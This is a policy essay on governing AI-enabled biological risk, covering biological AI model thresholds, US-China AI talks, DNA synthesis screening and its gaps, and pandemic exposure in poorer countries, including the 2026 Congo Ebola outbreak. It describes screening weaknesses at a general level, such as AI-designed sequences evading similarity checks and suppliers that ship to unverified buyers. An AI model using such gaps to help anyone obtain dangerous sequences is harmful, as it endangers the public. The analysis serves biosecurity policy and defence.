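Organisations in the United States and China built most of the models in the Epoch database. The United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland come next, and many other countries have a few models each. The location data cover only about 72% of models, so the ranking is approximate. These six governments could regulate most of the field, but they would mainly be regulating universities, which lack the safety teams and revenue of a frontier firm. About 29% of the models with known developers involved organisations from more than one country, so rules in those six countries would also affect some researchers elsewhere.

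Regulators also need a way to decide which models to test. They could count the operations used in training and test only models above a threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences (*Cutting-edge AI tools revolutionizing scientific research in life sciences*). The government has since rescinded the order (Peppin et al., 2025).

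The few biological models with published estimates took between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ operations to train, according to Epoch AI. The largest used a hundredth of the computation needed to reach the general threshold, and the smallest, which took about a day to train on a single chip, used a billionth. Even the lower threshold would cover only models near the top of the range.

Lowering the threshold further would cover many harmless models, because a biological model's size is a poor guide to its capabilities. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model* notes that larger models do not consistently outperform smaller ones in several classes of biological AI. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) finds that specialized tools still outperform large general biological models on specific tasks.

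Retraining an existing model takes even less computing power. In the Epoch database, 253 models are adaptations of earlier ones, and 58 of those build on a single family, ESM-2. Bloomfield and colleagues note that other scientists retrained Evo within weeks of its release, using a kind of viral data that its developers had deliberately left out, though the viruses involved were harmless. A small group of countries could still do a lot by testing the few base models that many others build on, but it would have to test them before their weights were public.

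Controlling data may work better than controlling computing power. Epoch AI considers the quantity and quality of data the tighter limit on biological AI, and *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* identifies a shortage of data on what biological sequences do. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore proposed testing smaller models too, if they were trained on especially sensitive data that few people could get. This would catch some of the models that a computing threshold misses. It would also make more countries relevant to governance, because a country with no AI industry can still hold such data in its laboratories.

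### Do the leading states agree with one another?

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China announced new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In late September their leaders met again in Washington and agreed on what the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it is due to meet by November. China's account, in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, also mentions talks on the risks and benefits of AI, as well as a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments took about four months to get from the first summit to a plan for further talks, which is roughly how long open-weight models take to catch up on Epoch's general index.

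Biology may be a topic for these talks, but neither government has confirmed it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that future discussions could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Unofficial US–China talks have laid some groundwork. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, a participant in seven years of these talks describes shared concern about AI-enabled biological risks.

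The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the US and China to set up a system for notifying each other of incidents, such as AI agents breaking into websites or cyberattacks shutting down hospitals, not a comprehensive set of rules. Both governments would first have to make their own firms report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. Such a channel would be of limited use against biological misuse, where the earliest warning may be a suspicious DNA order or an unusual cluster of patients, with no sign that AI was involved. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries currently allow.

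On September 29, the American firms Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as NDTV Profit (2026) reported in *'Robust Internal Control'*. These general measures could cover biological risks. However, the accord does not apply to the Chinese firms that develop the leading open-weight models or the universities that develop most biological models.

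Russia's position is much harder to establish. Lewis, writing before the September summit, described its thinking on AI risks as unclear and thought neither Russia nor China seemed willing to hold serious talks. China has since agreed to a dialogue, but Russia has given no similar sign. Russia is also outside both Bloomfield and colleagues' top four countries and Epoch's top six, so a group chosen for AI strength would probably leave it out, even though the American government believes it has a secret biological weapons programme. The countries that build the most AI and those most likely to misuse biology are different groups, though they may overlap.

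A small group of countries would also need to agree on what to restrict. Lewis compares the problem to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier states that restricts missiles above a certain range and payload. He thinks nobody yet understands AI well enough to set durable limits of that kind, and that governments should instead adapt existing agreements such as the BWC. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar quoted by Axios, similarly wants a better understanding of what biological models can do before governments regulate them. However, governments that wait can't apply rules to weights made public in the meantime.

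### Does the regime have to be global?

*Position: Without Global Governance, AI-Enabled Biodesign Tools Risk Dangerous Proliferation*, a paper from the AI conference NeurIPS, proposes an international registry that would classify biological design tools by risk. Only vetted users would have access to the most powerful tools, and an international reserve would give countries fair access to help in a health emergency. The paper particularly emphasizes the risk that sophisticated states might use AI to design new weapons. The registry would be weakest against those states, since a government that can build its own tools does not need to ask for access. It could do more against individuals and small groups, provided the tools were not already available to download.

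Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, addresses the same danger but focuses more on the two leading powers, the United States and China. He argues that they have a common interest in managing the risks from open models because those risks are not confined to any one state. He also proposes involving other partners, setting standards for screening the private development of harmful organisms, and sharing some intelligence, even between adversaries.

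At the model stage, most other states could add little. A low-capability country can't test a frontier model, and if it has no developers, a law on testing applies to nobody there. Its signature would mainly be a precaution in case a developer moved there later. Signing takes little effort and may be worthwhile, but a small group shouldn't delay its own tests while it waits for others to sign.

Biological AI models give more countries something to regulate. Chan and colleagues counted biological tools in 76 countries, many of them far behind the leaders in AI. A science ministry in one of these countries could require a risk assessment before a university publishes a sensitive model, even if the ministry lacks the equipment to test a chatbot. Only 2.5% of the models in the Epoch database have a documented risk assessment, so this simple requirement could make a real difference.

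Most countries have more urgent work to do beyond the model stage. NTI scores 178 countries below 50 out of 100 on their systems for preventing deliberate biological events. If a government with a small budget has to choose between training laboratory inspectors and sending people to negotiations about frontier models, the inspectors will probably do more for safety at home and abroad.

### Fairness is a separate argument

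If the United States and China could remove all the risk from AI models by themselves, there would be no safety reason to include other countries. Those countries could still object that the arrangement was unfair, because two governments would decide which scientists may use a powerful tool, and researchers in Nairobi or Dhaka might find it harder to pass the vetting than researchers in Boston.

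Bloomfield and colleagues use both kinds of argument. Their point about developers choosing the weakest rules is about effectiveness. They also want cooperation to extend beyond the main developer countries because people everywhere will bear the risks, which is closer to a claim about who deserves a say. Chesterman shows how few countries have a say now. In 2024 the UN estimated that only seven states had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none. He also stresses that a few private companies decide what to build and when to release it, so even a government in the small group may have less control than its membership suggests.

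Legitimacy can affect safety in the long run. States that had no part in writing a rule may be slower to adopt it, and they have an alternative to closed models if Chinese firms keep publishing strong ones. That alternative is also cheaper. In AISI's figures, one long test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a small group of countries restricts access to closed models and offers nothing in return, it may push poorer countries towards models it can't control. China wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance, a position that appeals to excluded states and may also serve China's interests.

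Waiting for everyone isn't always fairer, though. People in a country with few hospitals have more to lose from an outbreak than people in a rich one, so they may gain the most from a rule that a few governments adopt quickly. Inglesby's order, with national systems first and harmonisation later, could serve them well. But countries that join later would have to either accept rules they had no part in writing or reopen them.

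## Can DNA synthesis screening work if some countries do not adopt it?

A country whose government can't test AI models may still have a DNA supplier. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Geneva has mapped more than 700 companies in 81 countries that provide made-to-order DNA and RNA, including resellers and makers of DNA-printing machines. Screening therefore concerns many more governments than frontier model testing does.

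Experts disagree on whether DNA synthesis screening can work without every country. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) treats screening as close to a weakest-link good, in which the least strict suppliers limit everyone's protection. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, takes the opposite view and aims to cover more than 80% of suppliers by 2030. Both groups have a stake in screening. Sentinel Bio funds work on it, and two of Zakaria's co-authors belong to organisations that offer screening tools.

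### How screening works

A sequence designed by an AI model is harmless until someone makes the molecule. Laboratories usually order the DNA online from a commercial supplier. According to IFP, the material for one virus genome that scientists built in 2002 cost $300,000 then and would cost less than $1,000 today.

Sentinel Bio and its research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where a safeguard could act, such as the sale of pipettes and safety cabinets, and found none as promising. A DNA order reveals much more about the buyer's intentions than an order for pipettes because it shows what the buyer wants to make. Gene-length DNA is also hard to make well, so only about 200 firms worldwide sell it.

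Screening begins with software that compares the ordered DNA sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and flags the order if the resemblance passes a set threshold. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the comparison covers both the DNA and the protein it would produce.

The supplier's staff also check whether the customer's institution exists and whether the order fits the research the buyer describes. If doubts remain, they ask for more information, and they may refuse the order or report it. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises the US health department's guidance, which recommends that suppliers verify everyone who receives a "sequence of concern", meaning DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The guidance also recommends that all parties keep records of these transfers.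 Records can't stop an order, but they help investigators trace it, which may deter malicious buyers.

Suppose a university team orders part of a pathogen's gene to develop a diagnostic test. The screening software flags the order, and the supplier confirms that the team exists and has approval for its project, then ships the DNA. If a company with no laboratory placed the same order, the supplier should refuse it and report the customer, but a sequence check alone could not distinguish the two orders.

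### What screening misses

Screening software that looks for similarity to known sequences works less well on sequences unlike any in its database, and AI design tools can produce more of these. After a study in *Science* demonstrated the problem, developers updated their software, which made the problem much smaller. In June, IFP still ranked AI-enabled evasion below the simpler problem that many suppliers don't screen at all.

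By November, Sentinel Bio's staff were more worried. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) write that many screening procedures may need further updates because of what AI agents can now do, and that checking gene-length DNA is no longer enough by itself. Shorter sequences are harder to check because they carry less information about their purpose, and up to five times as many firms make them as make gene-length DNA.

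Some suppliers that claim to screen also do it badly. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory placed orders that should have raised concerns. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped the material, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose members promise to screen. The test probed one weakness, so it doesn't prove that these suppliers would miss an obviously dangerous order. But it does mean that counting the suppliers with a screening policy overstates the protection.

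A supplier admits in The Scientist article *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the consortium's arrangement is largely an honor system. Regulators can't easily replace it because, as *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points out, there is no agreed way to verify that a supplier screens effectively.

Benchtop synthesizers are machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Once a laboratory owns one, no outside supplier sees its individual orders, so each job goes unchecked unless the machine screens it. These machines also make it harder to predict where DNA will be made, because a country with no DNA supplier can start producing it as soon as one laboratory imports a machine. IFP says that few are in use so far, but expects them to spread and to make longer sequences.

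Manufacturers of benchtop DNA synthesizers could build in checks that work even when a machine is offline. IFP expects this to be far easier now than after laboratories have bought thousands of machines. Even so, in November Monrad and colleagues knew of nobody working full time on benchtop security.

### How many suppliers screen?

The answer depends on whether one counts orders or suppliers. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) gives an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. Yet Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of the more than 700 suppliers on IBBIS's map, or about 10%, have screening that outsiders can identify.

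Both figures could be roughly right, because a few large companies fill many of the orders. The five firms that founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 claimed about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to the consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The 10% is also a minimum, since some suppliers may screen without saying so. But for someone trying to avoid screening, the number of firms that don't screen matters more than their size, so the share of suppliers is a better guide to security than the share of orders.

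IBBIS also found that over 500 suppliers would need to screen to be sure of complying with policies that already apply to them, such as export controls and pathogen licences. Many governments may therefore need to explain and enforce their existing rules before writing new ones.

### Is 80% enough?

IFP bases its target partly on a model that the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande helped to build. The model follows an imaginary attacker, who may give up or attract police attention before ordering anything. Otherwise the attacker chooses a supplier, and succeeds if the supplier doesn't screen orders or if its screening fails. A supplier that catches the attempt may report it. If nobody intervenes, the attacker can try again.

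In this model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers achieves almost nothing, but the benefits grow quickly once coverage passes 50–60%. At 80%, IFP expects a substantial share of attackers to give up or get caught. The simple retry formula gave a much bleaker result at 80% because in it a refused customer just tries again. IFP's optimism depends heavily on what happens after a refusal, so a supplier with excellent screening software contributes less if its country has no authority that takes reports.

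The strategy also relies on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. The comparison shows how uncertainty can deter people, but it doesn't support a target of 80%, and in IFP's own model, low coverage is nearly useless for DNA. Partial deterrence is also more tolerable for car theft than for biological attacks.

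Keeping attackers uncertain about which suppliers screen makes it harder to reward responsible suppliers, because buyers need to know which ones screen. IFP opposes public lists of suppliers that screen and prefers national mandates. Under a mandate, an attacker would have to assume that any supplier in the country might screen, even if some broke the rules.

IFP also gives each region's share of the roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, so readers can work out which regions need to participate to meet the target. The table assumes that every supplier in the listed places screens and that no others do.

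| Where all suppliers screen | Share of gene-length suppliers |
|---|---|
| United States | 25% |
| United States and EU | 36% |
| United States, EU and China | 69% |
| Every country except China | 67% |

The world can't reach the 80% target without Chinese suppliers. Even if every firm elsewhere screened, about two in five Chinese firms would have to as well. If every supplier in the United States, the EU and China screened, about a third of the suppliers in all other countries would still need to. Manifund's *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU*, a funding proposal, describes India as necessary too, because India has the third-highest number of custom synthesis companies on IBBIS's map. The target could still be met if many low-capability countries stayed out, but not if all the countries outside the three big markets did.

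### Which countries have rules?

No government in the table below had a screening mandate in force that covered its whole market. The entries on Europe, New Zealand and China come mainly from *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

| Place | Main instrument | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Takes full effect in October 2027 |
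| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers, if it passes | Stalled over its provisions on genetic modification |
| China | No national screening guidance | Nobody | Some large suppliers screen as IGSC members |

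The EU proposal is the strictest. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual global revenue, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. New Zealand's bill would also cover these machines and would make non-compliance an offence. The British guidance is similar in scope but has no penalties, although IFP notes that the government has since named mandatory screening as a priority. Zakaria and colleagues already count the EU and New Zealand as "adopters", although both measures are still proposals.

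China has no national screening rule, but two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the IGSC and attest that they screen. Their membership doesn't bind the country's other suppliers, and the test of 38 companies gives reason to doubt how much an attestation proves.

Singapore is harder to classify. Kato and colleagues find that publicly documented screening rules are uneven across Asia, and they warn against treating China, Japan, India and Singapore as a single model. IDT, a large American supplier with plants in Singapore and Belgium, says it screens orders and vets its customers. A multinational can therefore introduce screening in a country regardless of what local law requires, but it can also withdraw it.

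Governments could adopt an international standard, ISO 20688-2, instead of writing their own. *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* (Peresson, 2025) describes it as an overview of expected screening, with few details. The standard covers only double-stranded DNA, which leaves out some products that suppliers sell, and it doesn't oblige any country to act.

Many governments have done nothing about screening, and what might change that depends on the reason. According to Zakaria and colleagues, screening has not come up in many countries, and few people there oppose it. In *Voluntary Weapons Control*, van der Kley (2026) describes a deeper lack of interest, because biological weapons have been ineffective on the battlefield and states see little need to regulate the technology behind them. Templates and free software could achieve a lot if Zakaria and colleagues are right, but governments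 will also need money or outside pressure if van der Kley is right.

### The American policy of November 2026

On November 5 the White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, 15 months after the deadline set by an executive order. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. The rules take effect in stages until October 2027.

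To qualify, suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also run every order above a short minimum length through software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Benchtop machines must not run any job that such software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The biggest change is in enforcement. The previous framework, from 2024, only required suppliers to declare that they screened, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) noted that they could choose their own software. NIST will now test both the software and the suppliers. A grant recipient who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

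*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays to Chinese readers the mixed assessments of new US rules on synthetic DNA that several American experts gave *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but noted that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but objected that it leaves out the shortest sequences and applies only to federally funded researchers. He expects it to create a heavy workload for biosafety officers.

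Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University was more concerned about what the policy doesn't cover. It applies only in the United States and only to new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or replace older ones, but they don't have to. She also warned that someone could make a dangerous pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA, and she wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

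Esvelt's objection about funding is the easiest for Congress to resolve. A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis suppliers screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and cover every supplier that sells to American or foreign customers. Gronvall's point about other countries is harder to address because an American law can reach only foreign suppliers that do business in the United States.

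### Can access to the American market replace a treaty?

Mehta and Hopkins conclude that US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of global synthetic DNA orders without any negotiation. American buyers account for about 30–40% of the world's purchases, and a supplier that wants their business would have to follow American rules wherever it is based.

The evidence for "half" is thin. Mehta and Hopkins cite a personal communication from Casagrande, but their reference gives a different figure, that about 75% of American life-science research is federally funded. If purchases followed research funding, the November policy would directly cover about 23–30% of the world market. The true figure is probably lower, because pharmaceutical companies are major buyers and mostly spend their own money.

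The policy's influence could extend further if suppliers screened all their customers in the same way. Some will, because running one system is simpler than running two. IFP spoke to a supplier in Germany that started using better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. But that is a single case, and NTI notes that the new policy does not require suppliers to screen their private customers. Sequence checks will probably spread further than customer checks, because software costs little to run on every order, while each customer check takes work.

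Market access works best as leverage over large exporters, many of which already screen. It cannot influence a supplier that sells only to local or private customers. Researchers in 15 African countries told IBBIS in interviews that the suppliers they used did little or no screening. American pressure may not change this unless those suppliers also want American customers.

Politics could also weaken the incentive. Mehta and Hopkins describe calls for tighter measures against Chinese suppliers after federal agents discovered an illegal laboratory run by Chinese nationals near Las Vegas. If the United States shuts out a supplier for other reasons, that supplier has no commercial reason to follow US screening rules. A later president could also revise the November policy, much as President Trump withdrew the executive order behind the 2024 framework.

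A treaty would last longer, but it would take years to negotiate and would also need a way to check suppliers. The EU's law could fill some of the gap sooner. A supplier that refused to screen would then lose customers in both Europe and the United States. But neither law would make foreign companies share information about suspicious customers. Mehta and Hopkins say mistrust between the United States and China already makes such sharing difficult, and shared warnings are one of the best ways to stop a refused buyer from trying elsewhere.

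### What it costs small suppliers and poorer buyers

Checking sequences is cheap, and IBBIS offers free, open-source screening software called the Common Mechanism. NTI began the project with the World Economic Forum, and experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped develop it. IBBIS hosts it in Switzerland so that it doesn't appear to belong to any one country's system.

Checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so a manual check adds 7% to 20% to a new customer's first order, and an AI-assisted check adds less than 2%. A small supplier with 200 new customers a year would spend about $2,800 on manual checks or $240 on AI-assisted ones. It would also have to pay someone to investigate flagged orders and handle certification, and it has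 fewer sales than a multinational over which to spread those costs.

Screening also creates an incentive to free-ride. A British analysis cited by IFP found that mandatory screening would bring society £3.50 in pandemic prevention for every £1 spent, but a supplier in a poor country that screens its orders could still lose business to competitors that don't.

Customer checks may also disadvantage buyers in poorer countries. The checks rely on publication records and well-known institutions, so a legitimate scientist at a new university in Malawi may have to wait longer than one at Oxford. Strict suppliers that find such customers too much trouble may push them towards suppliers that do not check their customers. A shared credential could help by letting researchers prove their legitimacy once and use the result with every supplier. IFP favours this mainly to save money, but it could be especially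 useful to little-known laboratories if they can get the credential without a long list of publications.

### What low-capability countries can add

Zakaria and colleagues point out that a supplier in sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia may have nobody to tell about a suspicious order. The government of a country with suppliers could name an office to take such reports and pass serious ones to the police. This is one of the cheapest and most useful steps it could take, and it would give local suppliers some of the deterrent effect that IFP's model depends on.

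Zakaria and colleagues advise such governments to start with basic sequence checks, simple identity checks and record-keeping, and add more advanced measures later. They fear suppliers will give up if regulators demand the best available screening from the start. Their advice is sensible for suppliers that currently do nothing, although a weak system that never improves could give false reassurance. IBBIS's tools can help with the first steps, since they let suppliers screen orders against more than fifty regulatory frameworks. Speakers at a meeting that UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, helped organise in August said the tools could also help states meet their duties under the BWC.

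Governments can copy the American approach and pay only for DNA from suppliers that screen. A small country's research budget won't influence a multinational, but it may matter a great deal to a local reseller whose main customers are public universities. Resellers should get a free screening tool and some training before this condition takes effect, or they may lose the business to foreign competitors. Countries without suppliers can still apply the condition to the DNA their laboratories import, and require imported benchtop machines to have built-in screening.

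Countries that host suppliers matter most, because their laws apply directly to the companies. IFP's figures imply that about 60 suppliers of gene-length DNA are outside the United States, China and the EU, and roughly 20 of them would have to screen to bring the total to 80%. Richer countries host some of these companies, so the number in low-capability countries could be small. Foreign governments or foundations could pay for screening at a few dozen companies without waiting for a global agreement, as long as the host governments allow it and someone checks that the screening works.

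## Who bears the risks, and who receives the benefits?

A rich country that pays for screening in a poorer one might be giving charity, protecting itself or meeting an obligation. Which of these it is doing depends on who creates the danger from AI-assisted biology, who would suffer from it and who gains from the technology, and these are largely different groups of people.

### Who could cause harm?

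The means to cause harm are concentrated in richer countries. American and Chinese firms build most frontier models, and six governments could regulate most developers of biological AI models. The laboratories where people learn advanced virology are more spread out, but not evenly. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) describes "BSL-3+" laboratories, which add precautions to the second-highest level of containment. Most are in European cities, and no international guidance defines what the added precautions should be. Nearly all of this work is legitimate, but someone could misuse the skills and materials it involves.

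Poorer countries can be a source of danger too. In 2023 armed forces in Sudan seized the National Public Health Laboratory in Khartoum, which held live samples of cholera, polio and measles, and power cuts threatened their containment. A Think Global Health essay cites this case and argues that fragile states may not originate engineered threats but would suffer the most damage from them. The evidence about who would suffer most is much stronger than the evidence about where threats would originate. Few people have ever attempted a biological attack, so nobody can say with confidence where the next attempt will come from.

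### Who would suffer most?

Poor surveillance lets more people catch a disease before anyone responds to the outbreak, and a shortage of hospital beds means a larger share of them die, so each problem multiplies the damage from the other.

Suppose an outbreak starts with 10 cases and the total doubles every 10 days. One country detects it after 10 days, when it has 20 cases and a bed for each patient. Another detects it after 40 days, when it has 160 cases and only 50 beds. If 30% of treated patients and 60% of untreated patients die, 6 of these people die in the first country and 81 in the second. The second country has eight times as many cases but more than thirteen times as many deaths. It also has to trace the contacts of 160 people instead of 20, probably with fewer staff.

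Lack of money makes each step harder. A government in debt can't quickly hire contact tracers, and a family that lives on daily wages can't easily stay at home for three weeks.

A contagious pathogen can do this damage in a poor country even if it starts elsewhere, because travellers will carry it there. COVID-19 reached almost every country within months. This argument applies only to diseases that spread between people. The 2001 letter attacks used anthrax, which doesn't spread that way, and the cases were confined to the United States.

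The Global Health Security (GHS) Index, the best-known attempt to compare countries' defences, scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 using public information. NTI's *2021 Global Health Security Index finds all countries remain dangerously unprepared* (2021) reports an average score of 38.9 and no score above 75.9. The GHS Index's *Global preparedness* gives much lower averages for preventing the release of pathogens, with 18.7 for biosecurity and 20.9 for biosafety, and 178 countries scored below 50 on biosecurity. The world average for oversight of research that could also be used to cause harm was 2.6, according to the GHS Index's *China country summary page*.

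Many rich countries also have these low scores, so weak biosecurity is not specific to poor countries. Countries with the same score can also pose different risks to others. Where oversight is weak, a country with several high-containment laboratories endangers its neighbours, while one with none may endanger hardly anyone. Inadequate hospitals mostly harm the people who depend on them. GHS Index's *Advancing Collective Action and Accountability Amid Global Crisis* (2021) found that 176 of 195 countries had not published and implemented a national emergency plan for epidemics.

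The 2021 figures are five years old, and there is no newer global edition of the index. A 2026 index for Africa, covering 54 countries, found that preparedness was improving, but the GHS Index team warns that its data, collected between June 2025 and January 2026, may not fully reflect recent cuts in aid.

### Did the index predict anything?

The main criticism of the Global Health Security (GHS) Index is that its scores predicted COVID-19 outcomes poorly. The United States ranked first in both 2019 and 2021, but by December 2021 it had nearly 800,000 COVID-19 deaths, the most of any country (Devex, *2021 GHS Index finds world dangerously unprepared for future pandemics*, 2021). Jessica Bell, who helped write the index, told Devex that it was meant to identify gaps and start a discussion about filling them.

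That defence is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. An index of gaps can show that a country has laboratories and plans, but not whether its leaders will use them or its people will trust the advice they get. Simply comparing death counts is not a fair test either, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, which gave countries with young populations an advantage, and many poor countries recorded only a fraction of their deaths.

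The index is therefore decent evidence that a country lacks, say, a working laboratory network, but it doesn't reliably predict how many people would die there in the next pandemic. The claim that poor countries are more exposed needs evidence from actual outbreaks.

### The distribution of COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 is the best-documented case of what happens when a vaccine is scarce. According to Our World in Data, which collected national vaccination counts, about half the people in high-income countries had received at least one dose by July 2021, compared with about 1% in low-income countries. The shares were roughly three-quarters and one-tenth by January 2022, and about four-fifths and one-third by late 2023.

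In 2021 the main problem was the supply of COVID-19 vaccines. Rich governments had ordered doses in advance, and some had ordered far more than they needed. COVAX, the international scheme to buy vaccines for poorer countries, relied heavily on an Indian manufacturer, and India restricted exports when its own cases surged. COVAX had hoped to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered about half that. From 2022 doses were much easier to get, but many countries lacked the staff, refrigeration and public demand to use them quickly.

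Even a vaccine developed remarkably fast may reach the poorest countries a year or more late. COVID-19 killed elderly people most often, and low-income countries have few of them. With an equally contagious disease that killed children, the same delay would have led to many more deaths there.

### What the aid cuts did

In 2025 the United States withdrew its funding from the WHO, closed its aid agency USAID and cut staff at its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to Think Global Health, the United States had provided about a fifth of the WHO's resources, and the organisation faced a $2.5 billion shortfall that delayed surveillance work and led to staff cuts. Britain, Germany and Canada also reduced their health and development aid that year.

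The Democratic Republic of the Congo was especially exposed. American aid to the country fell from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $451 million in 2025, according to a campaigner quoted in Semafor's *Ebola outbreak prompts scrutiny of Trump cuts* (2026).

On May 15, 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by the rare Bundibugyo virus. The outbreak tested the same defences that an AI-assisted attack would, though nothing suggests that AI or an attacker played any part in it. *US funding cuts have hampered response to the deadly Ebola crisis* (Kent and Hansler, 2026) reports that the first death thought to be linked to the outbreak occurred on April 20. Local laboratories couldn't test for this virus, so health workers had to send samples more than a thousand miles to Kinshasa. The WHO thought the virus might have circulated for months before anyone detected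 it.

Sources disagree about how much of this delay the cuts caused. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, says that weakened surveillance contributed to late detection. It knows the region well, but it has a stake in the answer because it lost much of its American funding for outbreak preparedness in March 2025. A senior State Department official replied that USAID had no person or programme in the area that would have detected the virus. A former USAID official agreed that the agency had no programmes in Ituri, the province where the outbreak began, but said that it would have helped to coordinate everyone else. The WHO attributed the delay to the unusual strain, poor health infrastructure and local conflict.

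There is stronger evidence that the cuts slowed the response once the outbreak was known. Emergency teams had to fly in gloves, masks and gowns that clinics would previously have had in stock. *How Trump's America First policy hit the Ebola response in Congo* (Abutaleb, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), which draws on conversations with more than 50 people, also describes gaps in the supply of medicines. The American government stopped its citizens from flying home within 21 days of being in Congo, which discouraged volunteers. At the treatment centres of one American charity, the share of American staff fell from 80% to about 20%. The US health department disputes this account and points to its work in Africa and at home.

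By November 26 Congo had 12,021 confirmed cases and 5,904 deaths, according to Reuters' *Congo’s Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak*. Only 15% of new cases were already known to health workers as contacts of a patient, so most chains of infection were still going unnoticed. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records 720 deaths in the three weeks to mid-November, 452 of them outside treatment centres. Travellers also took the virus to Kenya and Nigeria, where it seems to have stopped spreading.

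Ebola responders have achieved a lot since May. According to a statement by the UN and its partners in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), the number of laboratories able to diagnose the disease has grown from two to more than two dozen, and most of the early centres of infection are under control. But health care has been attacked more than 80 times since the declaration, and more foreign money for surveillance would not have ended the violence.

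Catching up with an outbreak is expensive. The WHO and its African partner agency need $1.576 billion for the six months from November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026). That's more than the $949 million fall in American aid to Congo in 2025, most of which would have gone to things other than surveillance. The comparison suggests that even a modest chance of preventing the outbreak would have been worth a lot of money, though it doesn't prove that the aid would have prevented it.

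### Access to treatments and vaccines

A licensed Ebola vaccine, Ervebo, already existed, but it targets a different species of the virus. Congo had no approved vaccine or treatment for the species it faced. The table shows what happened to the main countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | What happened in 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| MBP134, an experimental antibody drug | The United States first reserved it for Americans, then sent doses for trials in June | Access to the American stockpile, then safe storage and patient monitoring |
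| Ervebo, the existing vaccine | An international stockpile released 70,000 doses in August | Nobody knew whether it protected people against this virus |
| New vaccines for this virus | Early trials began in Britain in July and in Canada in August | No finished product, and too little money for a large trial |

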